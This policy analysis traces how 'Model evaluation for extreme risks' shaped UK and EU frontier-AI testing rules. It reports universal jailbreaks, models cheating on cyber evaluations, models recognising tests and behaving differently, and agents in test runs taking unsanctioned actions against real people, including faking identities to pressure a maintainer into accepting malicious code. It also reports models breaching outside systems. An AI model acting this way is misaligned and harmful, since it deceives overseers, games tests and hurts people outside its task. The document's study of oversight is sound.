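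In one uplift study, non-experts with access to frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group using only the internet. The institute also found "universal jailbreaks", methods of bypassing safeguards across many harmful requests, in every system it tested. Finding one took an expert ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

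The institute's programme covers at least five of the paper's nine capabilities: cyber-offence, weapons, persuasion, AI development and self-proliferation. It also includes alignment evaluations, which the American commitments had left out. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) described the institute's methods, and the same month the institute published an update on tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research. The programme is the most complete version of the paper's two-part scheme to come out of the British and American policies.

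In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations from start to finish. The Trends Report had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can manage was doubling about every eight months. By May, according to AISI, it was doubling every few months. In July the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which makes a high score harder to interpret.

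On 28 July, the institute's security team discovered a more serious failure when it noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. The testers had run a cyber challenge 122 times on seven models, with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in ten of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

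In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented online identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. "Model evaluation for extreme risks" had listed harm during testing among the hazards of evaluation, and had warned that a badly managed test for self-proliferation could lead to actual self-proliferation. The institute has since tightened its network controls and begun introducing live monitoring. In September it found that GPT-6 Astra carried out similar attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

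### Access, and models that recognise a test

The institute relies on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. In February 2024 it reported that it had begun testing models before release. Two months later Politico reported that several companies, including OpenAI and Meta, had not yet given it pre-release access. Jack Clark of Anthropic, one of the paper's 21 authors, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Cooperation improved later that year, and the institute tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 jointly with its American counterpart. Its access was still voluntary in August 2026, as Shepparton News, an Australian newspaper, noted in its story on the July incident.

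AISI's access to models can also be limited. In 2023 the government advised companies to let evaluators fine-tune models, but AISI wrote in 2025 that it often could not do so. It also does not always give models as much computing time or as many custom tools as a determined attacker might. AISI may therefore underestimate what the models can do.

When the government launched the AI Safety Institute, it said that the institute was not a regulator and that its tests would not designate any system as safe. The government says the findings help companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions". The tests are therefore similar to the external audits the paper describes, which can be one input to a judgement about whether a model is safe to deploy, but the companies still make the decisions.

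"Model evaluation for extreme risks" raised the possibility in 2023 that a model might behave well only under evaluation, and the evidence on whether models can recognise a test has grown since. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for signs that models were deliberately underperforming. It found no model reasoning openly about underperforming, but in a few cases models noticed they were being evaluated and acted differently. The search could detect only what models wrote down. In a separate experiment in April 2026, an agent inside a sealed test environment worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its staff, despite the testers' countermeasures.

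The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which Bengio chaired, concluded that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

A model can also mistake the real world for a simulation. In one of the incidents that Anthropic investigated, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. AISI could not establish how far the agents in its own July incident believed the same. If they did, their conduct is weaker evidence of what they would do if they knew they were acting in the real world. Such conduct is still dangerous, because a model can harm real people even if it believes they are part of an exercise.

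### No legal duty to evaluate

In November 2026 no UK law required a company to evaluate a frontier model before releasing it. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that, after two years in office, the government was still struggling to agree how far the rules should go. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grew louder.

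In October 2026 ministers proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If ministers used this power for the institute's testing, the institute would no longer depend on companies' goodwill. The clause would not by itself require developers to run their own tests or withhold a model that failed.

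MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in British policy in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. They found that Britain lacks, among other things, statutory powers to gain access to models, independent verification of companies' safety claims, safety evidence before release, and a power to stop dangerous activity. Those four gaps cover most of what the third and fourth recommendations of "Model evaluation for extreme risks" would have required.

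## Model evaluation duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union had been drafting its AI Act for two years when "Model evaluation for extreme risks" appeared. Shevlane and colleagues mentioned the draft in their introduction as an example of rules that judge AI by where people use it, and objected that a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities could pose risks even in areas that look low-risk. The draft classed software for screening job applicants as high-risk, but mainly required an ordinary chatbot to disclose that it was a machine, even if it could help someone build a weapon. The final Act of 2024 has separate rules for models and legally requires developers of the most capable ones to evaluate them.

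### How models entered the Act

The European Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. It listed high-risk areas such as recruitment, education and policing, and set no separate duties for general-purpose models.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, addressed general-purpose systems in its negotiating text of 6 December 2022, a week after ChatGPT's release. It extended the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might put to a high-risk use, and left the Commission to adapt those requirements later. Providers could avoid these duties by ruling out such uses in good faith. The Council thus placed duties on the makers of general-purpose systems, but still judged risk by how a system might be used.

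The European Parliament went further on 11 May 2023, when its internal market and civil liberties committees voted for a new article on "foundation models". Developers would have to reduce foreseeable risks before release, whatever the model's eventual use, and assess safety through methods such as "model evaluation with the involvement of independent experts". The committees voted 13 days before the paper was published. The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June, three weeks after publication, but the article was already in the committees' text.

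Someone at the paper's February events could have shared its ideas in Brussels early, but the committees' article shows no sign of this. The article contained no list of dangerous capabilities and applied to all foundation models, not only those at the frontier.

The special tier for the most capable models came out of the negotiations between Parliament and the Council that autumn. In October Spain, which then chaired the Council, suggested stricter duties for very capable models. In November France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules on foundation models and argued for codes of conduct instead. On 8 December the negotiators agreed that documentation duties would apply to all general-purpose models, and that duties to evaluate and reduce "systemic risk" would apply only to the models that posed it.

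The Act's rules on models, and the idea that they should include evaluation, therefore cannot have come from the paper. It could have contributed to the tier, which is closer to the paper's focus on frontier models than Parliament's version was. But by December the negotiators had many other texts to draw on, including the White House commitments, Executive Order 14110 and the Bletchley Declaration.

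One of their sources is easy to identify. Recital 110, the part of the Act's preamble that describes systemic risks, names these among others:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- offensive cyber capabilities;
- control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure;
- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- bias, disinformation and loss of privacy;
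- loss of control over models that are not aligned with human intent.

Most of this list follows, nearly word for word, the code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 countries published on 30 October 2023. Recital 110 attributes the list to "international approaches". The G7 code in turn resembles the White House commitments of July, which also cover tool use and self-replication. If the paper affected recital 110, it probably did so through both of these documents, and its effect on the White House commitments is already doubtful.

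The Act does not cite the paper or any other research on testing AI models, though background studies commissioned by EU institutions might. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) cites "Model evaluation for extreme risks" on how evaluations inform regulators and, in the next sentence, calls the EU the first mover in government-mandated evaluations of general-purpose AI. This is evidence of the paper's standing among researchers, but it does not show whether legislators had read it.

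### What the law requires

Article 51 of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, has such capabilities. A developer can argue that its model does not belong in the class despite being above the threshold, and the Commission can add a model below it whose capabilities or impact are equivalent. The article also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it outdated.

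Article 55 gives developers of these models four duties. They must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). They must assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release and use. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

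The first duty goes beyond Executive Order 14110, which did not explicitly require companies to run tests. But Article 55 does not mention outside auditors or set a test result that would bar a release. The Act leaves the details to a code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply. Those that do not sign must show compliance another way.

### The Code of Practice and its drafters

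Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Every signatory must assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other systemic risks that its model might pose.

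An appendix to the chapter separates a model's capabilities from its "propensities", or tendencies to behave in certain ways, as the paper did with its two kinds of evaluation. The appendix also matches the paper's list of dangerous capabilities much more closely than recital 110 does.

| The paper's list, 2023 | Recital 110, 2024 | Code of Practice, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Yes | Yes |
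| Weapons acquisition | Yes | Yes |
| Self-proliferation | Self-replication | Self-replication |
| AI development | Training other models | Automating AI research |
| Deception | No | Yes |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Only as disinformation | Yes |
| Long-horizon planning | No | Yes |
| Situational awareness | No | Knowing when it is under evaluation |
| Political strategy | No | No direct counterpart |

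The propensities listed in the Code include a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, resistance to having goals changed, power-seeking, and collusion with other AI systems. "Model evaluation for extreme risks" had recommended that alignment evaluations test for an overlapping set: power-seeking, resistance to shutdown, and collusion with other systems against human interests.

The British government had already used similar language in 2023, so the Code's wording alone is weak evidence of the paper's influence. A more direct link is that Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the paper, also helped draft the Code. Bengio chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation, and Anderljung was a vice-chair of the group on companies' internal risk management and governance. Both are among the nine chairs and vice-chairs named on the finished Safety and Security chapter.

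Neither Bengio nor Anderljung led the working group on risk assessment and evaluation. Its chair was Matthias Samwald, a researcher in Vienna who is not one of the paper's 21 authors. Bengio and Anderljung had also written much about AI risk in the two years since the paper. Even so, the Code shares both content and authors with the paper, which makes it the part of EU policy where the paper's influence is most plausible.

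### One model from training to release

A company planning a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations has two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that the model will cross the threshold. If it has signed the Code, it also needs a written framework that defines tiers of risk, mostly by capability, and the safeguards each tier requires.

During training, the company runs quick, largely automated tests at points it set in advance, such as after a given amount of computing. Halfway through, the model scores far higher than expected on the cyber tests. The company has to reconsider its risk assessment and decide whether it can safely continue training.

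The company must carry out the full evaluation before it releases the model. Its testers must try to bring out everything the model can do, for instance by giving it tools or training it further. Under the Code, independent outside evaluators must then test it too, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the company searched early and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

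The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. If the model has reached the tier at which it could seriously help attackers and its safeguards are too weak, the Code commits the company to withhold or restrict the model until that changes. Otherwise the company can release it and send the AI Office a report with the test results and its reasons for thinking the release is safe. The company keeps monitoring the model, reports serious incidents, and updates the report when the risk changes materially.

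This sequence closely follows the workflow in "Model evaluation for extreme risks", including the checks on an unfinished model. The commitment not to release a model with unacceptable risk is also close to the paper's fourth recommendation. However, the company itself decides which risks are acceptable, and it does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model.

### How much outsiders get to see

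The Code provides for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Evaluators can often only send a model questions and read its answers, and they tend to get days rather than weeks of access. The British AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

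Such limits can hide a danger, because a model with its safeguards switched on may refuse a request that it is able to carry out, and a tester who sees only the refusal cannot tell whether the model has the ability. More time also helps evaluators catch overestimates of a model's abilities, because they can repeat tests that gave surprising results.

Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access and matched each to one of the standards by which the Code defines "appropriate".

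| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers only | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Some internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible words | Substantial | A significant jump in capabilities | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | Full internals, and the ability to train the model further | Comprehensive | A step-change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the results | "More innovative" |

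The matching is Charnock and colleagues' own interpretation, and it does not bind the AI Office. If it is right, a company could meet the Code's lowest standard with a level of access that they themselves consider too limited for high-confidence results.

Companies have reasons to be cautious about giving outside evaluators access to their models. Someone with partial access to a model's internals may be able to work out its size and design, which are trade secrets. An evaluator with a version that never refuses could use it to plan a cyberattack, and one who works for several developers might carry know-how from one to another. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can mostly manage these problems with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and a dedicated liaison. That seems reasonable for sharing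 information and giving limited access to the model, but the privacy-preserving tools that might make the deepest access safe still need to become more efficient and easier to run at scale.

Companies also object more broadly to the burden of the rules. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to pause key parts of the Act for two years, saying its rules were unclear and overlapping. Meta refused to sign the Code that month, saying it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

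Meta's objection has merit on outside evaluation, which the Code requires but Article 55 does not. The argument about burden is weaker for the evaluation duties than for the rest of the Act, because these duties fall on the few companies that can afford a training run above the threshold, and most of those have signed the Code. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed in 2025, while xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

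### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. It still lacked that power in spring 2026, when European officials wanted to examine Anthropic's Mythos. OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. It later offered the agency access to Mythos, as Agence Europe reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

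An amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties on high-risk uses by 12 or 16 months but rolled back nothing already in force, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. As a result, the duties on models, a late addition to the Act, became enforceable before most of the high-risk rules that the drafting had started with.

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation, require developers to reduce risks, and restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as WSGR Data Advisor explained in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission's guidance, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, describes technical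 dialogue with companies as the "first tool of choice" and says most relevant developers have signed the Code.

The European Commission's testers may get far more than the "appropriate" access that companies promise to outsiders. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. It may appoint independent experts to run the tests, after checking their ties to developers over at least the previous 12 months. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin if there appears to be an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

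These powers bring the EU closer than Britain or the United States to the paper's third and fourth recommendations, though the Commission is not required to evaluate models. The Commission's capacity is also limited. Of the AI Office's 140 staff, 40 worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe, before the Commission added 38 people to monitor AI companies (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports these staff (European Commission, 2026, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

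The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions about Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies received requests, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about test runs that summer in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and Anthropic's attacked three organisations. In November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked both companies how they had changed their risk assessments since, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. The newsletter also carried an appeal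 from three civil society groups, who warned that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. Officially, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

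Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both companies' models escaped during testing. But Article 55 covers systemic risks that arise from a model's development, and people familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. If the exemption applies, the AI Office will have little power over dangerous capabilities that appear during training, which is where Shevlane and colleagues wanted the first line of defence.
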